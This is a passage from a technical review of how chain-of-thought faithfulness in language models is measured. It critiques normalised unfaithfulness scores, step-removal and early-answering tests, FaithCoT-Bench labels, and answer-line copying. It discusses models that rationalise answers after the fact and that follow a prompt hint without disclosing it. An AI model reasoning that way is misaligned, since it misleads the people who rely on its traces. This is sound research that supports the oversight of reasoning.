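The normalisation measures letter bias without any chain of thought. The model answers each question x, then answers a copy x̃ with the options shuffled, and the experimenters count how often it gives the same letter:

N = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[NoCoT(x) = NoCoT(x̃)]

normalised unfaithfulness = same-answer rate / N.

The normalised score measures the agreement between answers with and without a trace relative to the agreement that letter bias would produce anyway. Bentham and colleagues compared each score with accuracy across models and benchmarks using R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. R² was 0.025 for the raw same-answer rate, 0.740 for the normalised score and 0.862 for the rate with different orders. The first version, from 2024, reported 0.059 for the same order and 0.912 for different orders.

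The formula itself could create much of the jump from 0.025 to 0.740 that seems to reveal accuracy hidden inside the score. This objection is not in the paper, but it follows from the definition of N. If a model always chooses the right content on questions with K options, a random shuffle leaves that content on its old letter with probability 1/K, so N is 1/K. With four options, the formula divides this model's score by 0.25, quadrupling it. A model that always answers A has an N of 1, so its score does not change.

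If neither model uses its trace, both have a same-answer rate of 100%, but the normalised score is 1 for the model that always answers A and 4 for the one that is always right. The formula counts a change of letter as instability, even though the accurate model changed its letter to keep the same answer when the options were reordered.

The intermediate cases follow a simple rule. Let a model know the answer to a share k of the questions and choose A on the rest, again with no use of its trace. Then

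accuracy a = k + (1 − k)/K

N = (1 − k) + k/K = 1 + 1/K − a.

N falls by one point for every point of accuracy gained. With four options, the normalised score is 1 at 25% accuracy, 1.33 at 50%, 2 at 75% and 4 at 100%. The raw score would be 100% regardless of accuracy. If the accuracies of such models were spread evenly from 25% to 100%, the R² between accuracy and the normalised score would be about 0.88.

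Real models do not divide questions so neatly into those they know and those they answer with A, so this does not show how much of the published 0.740 is built in. The paper does not tabulate N, but it reports that larger models repeat the letter less often after a shuffle and the content more often, as the argument requires.

What N counts is somewhat ambiguous. The paper specifies the same letter, but Bentham and colleagues' slides say "the same answer", which could mean the same content. If N counted content, the model that always answers A would have an N of about 0.25 and a normalised score near 4. Normalisation would then make the smallest models look much worse, but the paper reports that it makes them look better. Counting letters fits the published pattern, and the team's released code should settle this.

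Even on that interpretation, the equation as written supports the abstract's statement that unfaithfulness "drops significantly" for small models only if the drop is relative to capable models, whose scores rise. Dividing by N cannot lower a score, because N cannot be greater than 1.

### Accuracy without the normalisation

The link with accuracy already appears in the raw scores of the models that can do the tasks, so it does not depend on this formula. Across the 24 combinations of a Llama 2 model and a benchmark, the published tables give an R² of about 0.87 between accuracy with a chain of thought and the same-answer rate, whether the two conditions use the same shuffled order or different ones.

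The pooled R² of 0.025 is low because the data mix two groups of models. Small Pythia models have same-answer rates near 100% and accuracies near 25%, while Llama 2 has high same-answer rates only where its accuracy is high. A straight line through both groups is nearly flat. Either removing letter bias or leaving out the models that cannot do the tasks reveals the correlation.

R² would also be high if the answers with and without a trace were unrelated. If accuracy on four-option questions were the same with and without a trace and varied evenly between 25% and 100%, the agreement expected by chance would correlate with accuracy at an R² of 0.94. The correlation therefore cannot show whether the models used their traces.

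Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it better shows how much agreement remains. The table applies it to Llama 2 70B with one shuffled order. The first three columns of figures come from Bentham and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them. The table omits TruthfulQA because the number of options varies between its questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Same-answer rate | Expected if independent | Kappa |
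|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 42.1% | 39.6% | 58.5% | 28.3% | 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.3% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 60.3% | 0.42 |
| ARC-Easy | 93.1% | 90.9% | 91.1% | 84.8% | 0.41 |
| HellaSwag | 73.8% | 57.4% | 66.0% | 46.1% | 0.37 |
| OpenBookQA | 80.0% | 73.4% | 74.2% | 60.5% | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 52.8% | 64.4% | 56.2% | 39.6% | 0.27 |
| AQuA | 27.6% | 37.8% | 36.6% | 21.7% | 0.19 |

LogiQA and ARC-Easy are 33 points apart on the raw score but level after the correction. MMLU and AQuA have low corrected scores, and they are the only benchmarks in the table where the chain of thought improved accuracy. It reduced accuracy on the other five, by 16 points on HellaSwag. The corrected score therefore separates out the tasks where the reasoning helped, which are partly obscured in the raw score by differences in accuracy.

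The scaling trend also disappears. On these seven benchmarks, Llama 2's average same-answer rate rises from 58.3% at 7 billion parameters to 65.6% at 70 billion, but its average kappa is 0.37 at both 7 billion and 13 billion and 0.35 at 70 billion. In this family, higher accuracy is enough to explain the apparent loss of faithfulness in larger models.

That result needs qualifying because kappa counts agreement due to question difficulty as if it were agreement between the two conditions, and letter bias inflates kappa for the smaller models. When the option orders differ, which penalises letter bias, the average kappa is lower and rises from 0.23 to 0.28. For ARC-Easy, where few answers could change, sampling error alone is about 0.06. These figures show how little of the original trend one can safely attribute to the relation between trace and answer, but they do not make kappa a measure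 of faithfulness.

### What the score measures in a capable model

One interpretation of the correlation is that the same-answer rate is a poor metric because it actually measures accuracy. If so, researchers who rank models by it are ranking them by accuracy, and they should not draw conclusions about the models' reasoning until they have removed that effect.

The other possibility is that the rate correctly measures how often a model needs the text, and that capable models do need it less. The mistake would then be calling this lower need unfaithfulness. Someone deciding whether to pay for longer reasoning can use the rate without adjustment, but it doesn't show whether the trace describes the computation.

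These readings are compatible because they concern different uses of the score. Correcting for accuracy removes some information about how much a model needs its chain of thought, but comparisons between models are misleading without the correction.

Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful reasoning. They note that highly capable models often write reasoning that people find plausible. If an unchanged answer meant that a model had not reasoned as it described, they argue, these models would reason differently from people precisely on the tasks they do well, which would be odd. This argument casts doubt on the idea, though it doesn't refute it, because models might in fact reason differently on those tasks. But human experts also often know an answer before they spell out the steps, and nobody takes this alone as proof that the steps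 are wrong.

They suggest that larger models may hold the reasoning steps in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A small model might have to write "copper is a metal" and "metals conduct electricity" before it can tell whether a copper spoon would carry a current. A larger one could use the same two facts internally and answer immediately. Its trace would then be post-hoc but accurate, as in the Huhulian example.

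Bentham and colleagues propose a test for this but did not run it. Researchers would first use causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, to locate the parameters that correspond to each step in the trace. They would then disturb those parameters and, for comparison, an equal number chosen at random. If the trace is faithful, damage to the located parameters should harm the model's answers more than random damage does. The prediction is useful because it applies even when the answer never depends on the written text. A positive result would not show whether the model combined the facts in the order it stated.

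*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek et al., 2025) uses a test close to this one. The test changes a model's parameters so that it unlearns the content of a reasoning step, then checks whether the prediction changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies this test to questions that the model answers identically with and without a chain of thought. The same-answer rate would count all of these cases as unfaithful, but the unlearning test can still show that some steps mattered.

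In their slides, Bentham and colleagues leave open whether larger models have less faithful reasoning or current methods are unable to find evidence of faithfulness in them. They also ask whether faithfulness matters when a model does no better than chance. In their data, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model is guessing on ARC-Challenge, yet by the raw score it depends on its reasoning far more than Llama 2 70B does.

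### Accuracy and uncertainty in later metrics

Llama 2 and other models from its time are out of date. Later papers have looked for the link with accuracy using other metrics, and their results vary with what the experimenter does to the trace. None of the five papers discussed here repeats the experiment by Bentham and colleagues.

*RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that argues for a wrong answer. A model that follows this reasoning counts as faithful but gets the question wrong, so high accuracy does not cap the faithfulness score as it does when a trace is deleted. Across combinations of model and task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09 after controls (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). *RFEval* concludes that accuracy is not a reliable proxy for faithfulness in its setting.

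This does not contradict the finding about the same-answer rate. *RFEval* uses a different intervention and controls for the average level of each model and task, which removes the differences that produced the correlation in Bentham and colleagues' data. Before applying those controls, it found a shallow trend. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) likewise reports that higher accuracy on a dataset does not necessarily come with a smaller share of unfaithful traces.

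Some of the newer measures may depend more on the model's uncertainty than on whether its answer is correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its unfaithfulness scores and correctness. But its unfaithfulness score for the final answer rose with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across datasets and models. The same-answer rate tends to do the opposite and mark high-confidence answers as unfaithful, so two metrics with similar names can disagree about the same model simply because its answers have low entropy.

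Measuring changes in probability instead of counting changed answers does not solve this problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests a score based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is meant to measure how much a model relies on shortcuts around its written reasoning. In a model trained to repair code, it depended strongly on the entropy of the answer but did not consistently rise or fall with it. A score based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the input, varied much more smoothly over the same range.

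*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) finds that using such metrics to decide whether an individual trace is unfaithful "largely reduces to accuracy prediction".

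## Correct and incorrect answers in tests of single traces

Bentham and colleagues calculated their correlation across whole models and benchmarks, but someone reading a model's treatment recommendation wants to know whether to believe a single trace. They can't learn this from a same-answer rate over 500 questions, because even a model with a good average can write some misleading traces. To find out whether the intervention tests work on single traces, researchers need traces already labeled as faithful or unfaithful.

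### Human labels for individual traces

Shen, Wang and colleagues built such a set for *FaithCoT-Bench*. They took 100 questions each from LogiQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA, and 78 biomedical questions (HLE-Bio) from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them, producing over 1,000 usable traces. All four models are now well behind the best available.

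Two annotators with expertise in language-model reasoning read each question, trace and final answer, then marked the trace as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. They were instructed to disregard whether the answer was correct. They discussed cases where they disagreed or had low confidence, cross-checked each other's labels, and discarded any trace they could not agree on. Their final Cohen's kappa, where 100 is perfect agreement, ranged from 81.0 to 97.2 across domains. Discussing and discarding cases would have raised these figures, so they don't show how often two people working separately would agree.

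The annotators could not see the model's computation, so they looked for signs in the text. Some signs, such as arguing only for the chosen option, point to post-hoc reasoning. Others suggest that the answer does not follow from the steps. The most common sign was a skipped step, which made up about a quarter of the total.

In one published example, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it never stood for anything. The annotators marked the trace unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, although the steps contain no obvious reversal. Even when the flaw is clear, annotators who apply such a label are identifying a defect in the written argument and inferring from it that the model reached its answer some other way.

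### Intervention tests against the labels

Shen and colleagues scored eleven detectors against these labels. Two were simple baselines, random guessing and a measure of text fluency. Five edited the prompt or the trace by adding mistakes, shuffling the options, removing steps, early answering or paraphrasing. Two used the model's probabilities, and two used another language model to judge the separate steps or the whole trace. The table gives some of the kappas for agreement with the annotators, multiplied by 100.

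| Detector and question set | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes, AQuA | 54.0 | 10.7 | 42.1 | 29.9 |
| Adding mistakes, HLE-Bio | 1.9 | 27.6 | 6.3 | −15.2 |
| Early answering, AQuA | 33.7 | 8.5 | −5.4 | 13.4 |
| Early answering, TruthfulQA | −10.2 | −10.5 | −0.8 | 38.8 |
| Removing steps, AQuA | 28.0 | 9.0 | 40.8 | −2.6 |
| Removing steps, HLE-Bio | 0.5 | −1.8 | −15.6 | 46.2 |
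| Judge of the whole trace, AQuA | 63.2 | 66.5 | 46.0 | 44.7 |

On AQuA, the test that adds mistakes agrees fairly well with the annotators for Llama but hardly at all for Qwen. On the biomedical questions, agreement is higher for Qwen. Kappa is negative in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set for early answering, and in 8 for removing steps.

Much of this variation is noise. No combination has more than about 100 traces, so the standard error of a kappa is about ten points or more. The random guesser, whose true kappa is zero, scored from −21.2 to 6.5. But the 43-point gap between Llama and Qwen on AQuA is nearly three standard errors, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

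Shen and colleagues argue that an edit is informative only if it changes a step the answer depends on, and that the steps in algebra problems are more tightly linked than those in factual questions. That could explain why adding mistakes does well on AQuA for some models, but not why it does much worse for Qwen on the same questions. Qwen may have recovered from the added mistakes more often, since it answered 88.6% of the questions correctly and Llama 75.3%, but nobody has tested this.

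A later evaluation on the same benchmark reverses the pattern across question sets. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one (0.5 is chance). With Qwen3, early answering reached 0.77 on TruthfulQA and 0.72 on LogiQA, but only 0.60 on AQuA. In the original evaluation, AQuA was the best of these three sets for early answering with both Llama and Qwen2.5. A threshold or procedure checked on one model and one kind of question evidently can't be carried over to another.

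### How much a wrong answer gives away

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi asked how much of a detector's success comes from spotting wrong answers. They used the 1,303 traces in the public release of FaithCoT-Bench whose labels record both faithfulness and correctness:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |
| Incorrect answer | 281 | 233 |

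Of the 340 unfaithful traces, 233 (69%) end in a wrong answer. The annotators judged 45% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers. A rule that labels a trace unfaithful when its answer is wrong and faithful when its answer is correct would therefore do quite well without using the reasoning at all. No deployed detector could use this rule, because it needs the answer key, but it is a baseline that other detectors should outperform.

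For the comparison, Angdembay and colleagues used the 633 traces that had all the necessary scores, all from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran the judge, GPT-4o-mini, on all 1,303 traces. It was given the question, options and trace but not the correct answer, and it scored unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. The table gives AUROCs for all traces and separately for correct and incorrect answers.

| Signal | All | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
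|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Step-removal score, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Step-removal score, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Prompted LLM judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Prefix instability, which is related to early answering, measures how much the model's answer probabilities change each time it sees another step. A separate model counts unsupported steps by checking whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it.

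Knowing only that the answer is wrong does at least as well as any of the metrics, though its lead over the best one, the reversed step-removal score, is within sampling error. The reversed scores also have an unfair advantage, because Angdembay and colleagues chose the direction after seeing which one worked.

The last two columns treat correct and incorrect answers separately, so a metric can't score well just by tracking correctness. On correct answers, three metrics separate faithful from unfaithful traces moderately well, though the count of unsupported steps seems to reflect little more than trace length. On incorrect answers, none does detectably better than chance. With 270 traces, the confidence interval for the reversed step-removal score reaches 0.598, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

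The judge is the only detector that beats the rule about wrong answers. Its score also predicts whether the answer is wrong, with an AUROC of 0.684, which probably contributes to its overall AUROC of 0.782. That cannot explain its results within the correct or incorrect group, where the answers are all correct or all incorrect. The judge does worse on incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.679. Pooling models that differ from one another slightly inflates this figure, which is between 0.60 and 0.66 within each model.

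The reliability of LLM judges is less settled than these numbers suggest. The judge in Wang, He and colleagues' evaluation reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on faithful and unfaithful traces) of only 0.67 on AQuA and 0.44 on HLE-Bio, where chance is 0.5. A judge also reads the same text as the annotators and looks for similar flaws. When they agree, the judge has successfully applied the annotators' standards, but neither has observed how the model reached its answer.

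The finding that unfaithful labels are concentrated on wrong answers has the same weakness. Annotators may look harder for flaws in a trace when they know or suspect that its answer is wrong, regardless of their instructions. Angdembay and colleagues concede that the annotators plausibly judged faithfulness with correctness in mind. They found the same difference between correct and incorrect answers when they repeated the analysis with the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label, but that label comes from the same annotation effort and could carry the same bias.

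The 69% also depends on the version of the data. In the benchmark paper's counts, 204 unfaithful traces have wrong answers and 185 have correct ones, so the share is 52%. Those counts imply an AUROC of about 0.64 for the rule about wrong answers. Shen and colleagues described the association between correctness and faithfulness in them as weak, with a correlation of 0.286. Correctness is a weak predictor of whether any one trace is faithful, but the metrics are weak predictors too.

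### Why the step-removal score points the wrong way

The step-removal score is the benchmark's measure of how much an answer depends on its trace. For a trace with T steps that ends in answer a*, it is

score = (1/T) · Σ |P(a* | full trace) − P(a* | trace without step i)|.

The experimenter deletes one step, keeps all the others, measures the new probability of the original answer, and repeats this for every step. The score is the average size of the change in probability. A high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning.

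A model might give D a probability of 0.95 after reading the whole four-sentence Huhulian trace. If the model can multiply 0.24 by 0.3 without writing it down, deleting each sentence in turn might leave probabilities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.89. The changes are 0, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.06, so the score is 0.045. If the model can't do the multiplication unaided, the probabilities might fall to 0.75, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.65, for a score of 0.35.

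On the 633 traces, the AUROC of 0.349 means that a random unfaithful trace had a lower score than a random faithful one only about 35% of the time. Guessing would be right more often. The average scores show where the problem lies:

| Label | Mean step-removal score |
|---|---|
| Faithful, correct answer | 0.230 |
| Faithful, incorrect answer | 0.371 |
| Unfaithful, incorrect answer | 0.397 |
| Unfaithful, correct answer | 0.405 |

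The metric rates faithful traces with correct answers as distinctly less faithful than the other three groups. Angdembay and colleagues argue that a model that really solved the problem can derive the answer again from the question and the remaining steps when one is deleted, so the answer's probability barely changes. If, by contrast, the model wrote a rationalisation for an answer it could not derive, the answer depends entirely on the text, and deleting part of it makes the answer less probable.

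This can be reconciled with the argument behind the intervention tests, that editing post-hoc reasoning should not change the answer, if a model can settle on an answer in one trace without firmly preferring it overall. Suppose a model gives option B a 40% chance and happens to start writing a case for B. By the end, the text has pushed B close to certainty, and removing some of it makes the other options more likely again. Although the reasoning is post-hoc, B's final probability depends heavily on it.

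The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it on these traces by checking whether the models could derive the answers again. Question difficulty might produce the same pattern without any rationalisation. A model's answer is less certain on a hard question, so deletions change its probabilities more. The model is also more likely to write a poor argument that annotators mark down. In FaithCoT-Bench, the share of unfaithful traces on LogiQA rises from 18% for easy questions to 38% for hard ones.

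Angdembay and colleagues found the same inversion on traces whose labels did not come from annotators. They took problems that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again with a hint in the prompt, which said that the user thinks the answer is X, where X was the correct option. They kept the traces in which the model switched to that option without mentioning the hint and compared them with traces from problems it had solved unaided. The step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

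This removes the annotators' bias but not the role of difficulty. The comparison traces come from problems the model could already solve, where one would expect little dependence on the text. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result more as a repetition of the mechanism than as independent evidence about faithfulness. A wrong first answer was also partly due to chance, since Llama solved 59% of the "failed" problems when it tried once more without the hint.

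The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the benchmark's own scores, the AUROC is 0.43 for one of the two open models and 0.29 for the other, so the inversion is much weaker in the first. The benchmark was released without the code that computes the score. Angdembay and colleagues rebuilt the score from its description, and their values for 30 traces correlated with the published ones at 0.71, so the rebuilt score is close to the original but not the same measurement.

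The inversion may also be due to the labels. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against treating people's opinion of an explanation as evidence of its faithfulness, and the annotators' judgements, however careful, are still opinions. If the model sometimes writes a tidy derivation for an answer it reached another way, the annotators will mark the trace faithful and a low step-removal score will be correct. Even so, the score does not match expert readers' judgements about which traces to trust, so it cannot replace them. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) and other papers on newer detectors test their methods against the same labels, so their results are subject to the same uncertainty. Other researchers have built cases where they know how the model reached its answer.

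### Keeping only the correct answers

If wrong answers cause so much trouble, an obvious remedy is to leave them out. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task. They tested three models on bracket matching, logical deduction and grade-school arithmetic. For each trace, they corrupted one step, cut everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell:

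score = 100 · (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|.

The margin is the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect answer, scaled so that models are comparable. If corruption shrinks the margin from 4 to 1, a 75% drop, the score is 75.

This formula gives another reason to require a correct answer. When the model is wrong, the margin starts out negative. If corrupting a step moves it from −2 to −1, the score is −50, which Ye and colleagues would read as reasoning that gets in the way of the correct answer. But if corrupting the step makes the model less confident in its wrong answer, the model was relying on that step.

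The filter also clearly benefits simpler tests. Because every original answer is correct, any changed answer is a change from right to wrong. The count no longer includes changes from wrong to right or from one wrong option to another.

It does not remove the effect of accuracy, however, because it leaves a₀, the model's accuracy without a trace, as it was. If the experimenter deletes the whole trace and looks only at questions that the model got right with it, then

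(a₁ − a₀)/a₁ ≤ change rate ≤ (1 − a₀)/a₁,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. This follows from counting the questions that the model can get right in one condition and wrong in the other. For Lanham and colleagues' model on ARC-Easy, with an accuracy of 96% in both conditions, at most 4.2% of the remaining answers could change, which is about half the ceiling for all questions. On AQuA, with 28% and 43%, at least 35% would have to change. Someone who filtered both tasks would still find a large difference, and accuracy alone would guarantee it.

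Ye and colleagues measure margins after corrupting a step, so these exact limits do not apply to their scores. High accuracy without a trace probably still lowers the scores, as it does with other planted mistakes. It is also unclear how strictly they filtered for correct answers. They report a score of 12.5 for Gemma-2-9B on bracket matching, but they also report its accuracy there as 0%, which should have left no correct answers to test.

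Filtering also changes which traces the result describes. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out by how much. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the model responds to an edit as it should. The average of A over correct answers differs from its average over all traces by

gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

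This is an identity, so it holds for any model. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the model responds properly to the edit on 48 of those and on 20 of the 40 wrong ones. The rate is 68% for all traces and 80% for the correct ones, so keeping only correct traces raises it by 12 points. The two rates are the same if the model responds properly equally often on correct and incorrect traces.

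Measuring the gap requires knowing the proper response even when the first answer was wrong. Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems whose steps form a known network, so a program could calculate what the answer should become after each edit. In their main run, with 1,000 problems and GLM-5.3, keeping only the correct answers raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points. The gap was positive in all four model deployments they tested.

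Part of the gap between correct and incorrect answers comes from problem difficulty. Problems with more operations tend to produce more errors and fewer proper responses, so filtering for correct answers selects easier problems. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the gap in the main run and as little as 21.9% in another, and Pan and Pan do not explain the rest.

Selecting only correct answers can also create a relationship between two unrelated things, which statisticians call collider bias. A model might get an answer right by following its written steps or by using a shortcut, such as a remembered solution, and the two might be unrelated on problems of equal difficulty. But if the model got a correct answer without a shortcut, it probably followed the steps, because otherwise it would have got the answer wrong. An analyst who saw only correct answers might therefore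 conclude that shortcuts displace reasoning, even though the selection produced the pattern. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main runs, so those runs do not show how large this effect is in practice.

Keeping only traces with correct answers can lower the score. Calculated from the group averages, the mean step-removal score is about 0.32 over all 633 FaithCoT-Bench traces and about 0.27 over those with correct answers. Here the filter makes the models look less dependent on their reasoning, because the faithful traces with correct answers have the lowest scores. Comparing a filtered result with an unfiltered one therefore requires knowing both the direction and the size of the gap.

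In a review of 18 papers, Pan and Pan found several kinds of selection that are easy to confuse. Some analyses keep only correct answers. Some keep questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, whether or not that answer is right. Others keep questions where a hint changed the answer. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace when the experimenter can tell what the proper response would be, and otherwise stating which traces the score covers.

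Keeping only correct answers on FaithCoT-Bench would discard 514 of the 1,303 labelled traces, including 233 of the 340 that the annotators considered unfaithful. The remaining test would be easier, because the metrics did no better than chance on the discarded traces. It would also lose the 281 traces in which, according to the annotators, the reasoning faithfully showed how the model made its mistake. For example, if a model misreads 24% as 20% in the Huhulian problem, calculates 6% and picks the wrong option, a reader can see from the trace exactly where the calculation went wrong.

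## What an edit changes besides the reasoning step

The last sentence of the Huhulian trace contains no reasoning. The model has already worked out 7.2%, and the sentence only adds that the answer is D. If an experimenter deletes it and the model picks another letter, the change still counts as evidence that the model relied on its reasoning.

Besides changing the reasoning, an edit can remove the stated answer or introduce text that the model would never have written, and the model may then repair the text as it continues. These side effects raise some scores and lower others, although intervention tests rely on the assumption that an edit changes only the reasoning.

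### The sentence that names the answer

Lanham and colleagues did not paraphrase whole traces because the answer is stated at the end. That stated answer also complicates early answering. On AQuA, the model's answers seldom matched its final answer until the last two steps of the trace, which the researchers took as a sign that little of the reasoning was post-hoc. In the Huhulian example from AQuA, those steps are the multiplication and the sentence that names D. We would expect such a late match if the model had to write out the multiplication to know the result, but also if it ignored the working and copied the answer as soon as it appeared.

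Copying alone can produce a high score. The invented batch of four-sentence traces used earlier to explain the AOC scored 0.30. Suppose instead that the first three sentences have nothing to do with the question, and the fourth names the answer. The share of matching answers would stay at 40% until the fourth sentence and then jump to 100%, for an AOC of 0.525. These traces would score as more faithful than the earlier batch even though they contain no usable reasoning.

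Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much of a model's sensitivity to errors in a worked solution comes from the line that states the answer. A model read a grade-school math problem from the GSM8K dataset with its solution, which typically ends with a line such as "The answer is 24", and then gave an answer. Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of the solution by swapping arithmetic operators and raising numbers by one. Corrupting the last third cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the other thirds did not lower it.

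When Garcia removed the answer line and corrupted the last third again, accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%. That is a drop of 4 points, compared with 76 when the answer line was included, although the other steps were the same. The 76-point drop therefore does not establish that the important reasoning happens at the end. The paper gives that drop for a set of 100 questions in one place and for a matched set of 300 in another, but the difference between the two drops is large enough that this inconsistency hardly matters.

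Garcia then combined correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong answer lines:

| Steps | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning, and reports that corrupted reasoning has an effect of only 1 to 5 points. That figure comes from the two rows with a correct answer line, where the model can copy the answer. When the answer line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. Both models therefore made considerable use of the steps, but accuracy doesn't show this when the answer line is correct.

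A line that states the answer can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. If an experimenter damages an early step but leaves that line in place, the model can still copy the answer, so its answer appears not to depend on the reasoning. The step-removal score in FaithCoT-Bench is open to this problem because the remaining steps include any that name the answer. Lanham and colleagues' adding-mistakes test largely avoids it by discarding everything after the altered sentence.

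Without an answer line, the steps can matter a lot. Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions define the key quantities early and do not repeat the answer at the end. Corrupting the first third of these solutions cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70%. These problems differ from GSM8K in more than format, so comparing the two sets is weaker evidence than the comparison in which only the answer line changed.

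Larger models may copy a wrong answer line less often. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time and Mistral-7B did so 98% of the time. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30% of cases and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. But Garcia used a more strongly worded wrong ending for the 7-billion-parameter models than for the larger ones, so size isn't the only difference between the two groups. Garcia tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

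Garcia's models were reading finished solutions, not writing them. In separate tests during generation, models settled on their final answer early less than 5% of the time. A model may compute its answer step by step as it writes a trace and still copy the answer when an experimenter gives the trace back.

### When the answer first appears

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when copying becomes possible. It splits one model's trace into ten segments and gives a weaker model the first segment, then the first two, and so on. The weaker model either has to answer immediately, as in early answering, or can continue the reasoning first.

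On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, weaker models that had to answer immediately gave 94.5% of their first correct answers at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, they gave 88.1% before that point. Both figures cover only cases where the original model was right and the weaker one was right at least once. The partial traces probably contained useful reasoning that did not show in the weaker models' immediate answers, though these models could also solve between 16% and 46% of the problems without help.

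Copying explains much less on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In 64.4% of cases, the first correct immediate answer came before the answer appeared in the trace, because the weaker models could often recall the answer or choose it from the options. Immediate answers on AIME mostly show whether the answer is already in the trace, while on MMLU-Pro they also reflect the model's prior knowledge.

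The AIME figure may be somewhat too high. Cheng and colleagues determined when the answer appeared by searching the trace for the correct number, but a small whole number can appear in the working for another reason. The experiment also used different models to write and read each trace, whereas in early answering the same model does both.

Copying the answer from the trace biases the AOC upward if the trace states the answer at the end, and downward if it states it early. In one AIME example, the trace first states the correct answer 70% of the way through, and the weaker models that had to answer immediately became correct only at or after that point. Once a model can copy the answer, removing later text will rarely change its response, so that text looks post-hoc even if the original model used it to check the result.

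How much of the trace an edit leaves intact also matters outside mathematics. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) reports tests on chemistry models whose traces make claims about functional groups, the parts of a molecule that largely determine how it reacts. Corrupting those claims changed 5.1% of 669 answers, while corrupting the input changed 41.3%. Swapping the entire trace changed about 30% of previously correct answers. The swap shows that these models depend on something in the trace other than the claims about functional groups. Someone who ran only the small edit would miss this and conclude that the models hardly use their reasoning.

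### Text the model would not have written

Garcia's experiment also shows that a seemingly harmless edit can cause unrelated errors. In one version, the text "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." replaced the answer line. Qwen 2.5-7B then gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign, and its accuracy was 6%. With a more neutral replacement, its accuracy was 27%, compared with 61% on the original solutions. Anyone who counted changed answers would have attributed errors caused by the odd wording to the removal of the answer.

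In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text after what comes before it. They call an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the text itself, for example because a person wrote it or because it comes from a different context.

Many common edits are off-policy. Lanham and colleagues suspected that rows of dots were unlike anything in the model's training, since long rows slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks. A different model wrote the mistakes planted in their tests, so the original model might not have made them. Truncation adds no reasoning text, but Cheng and colleagues note that models trained to reason at length may not naturally answer after an abrupt cut.

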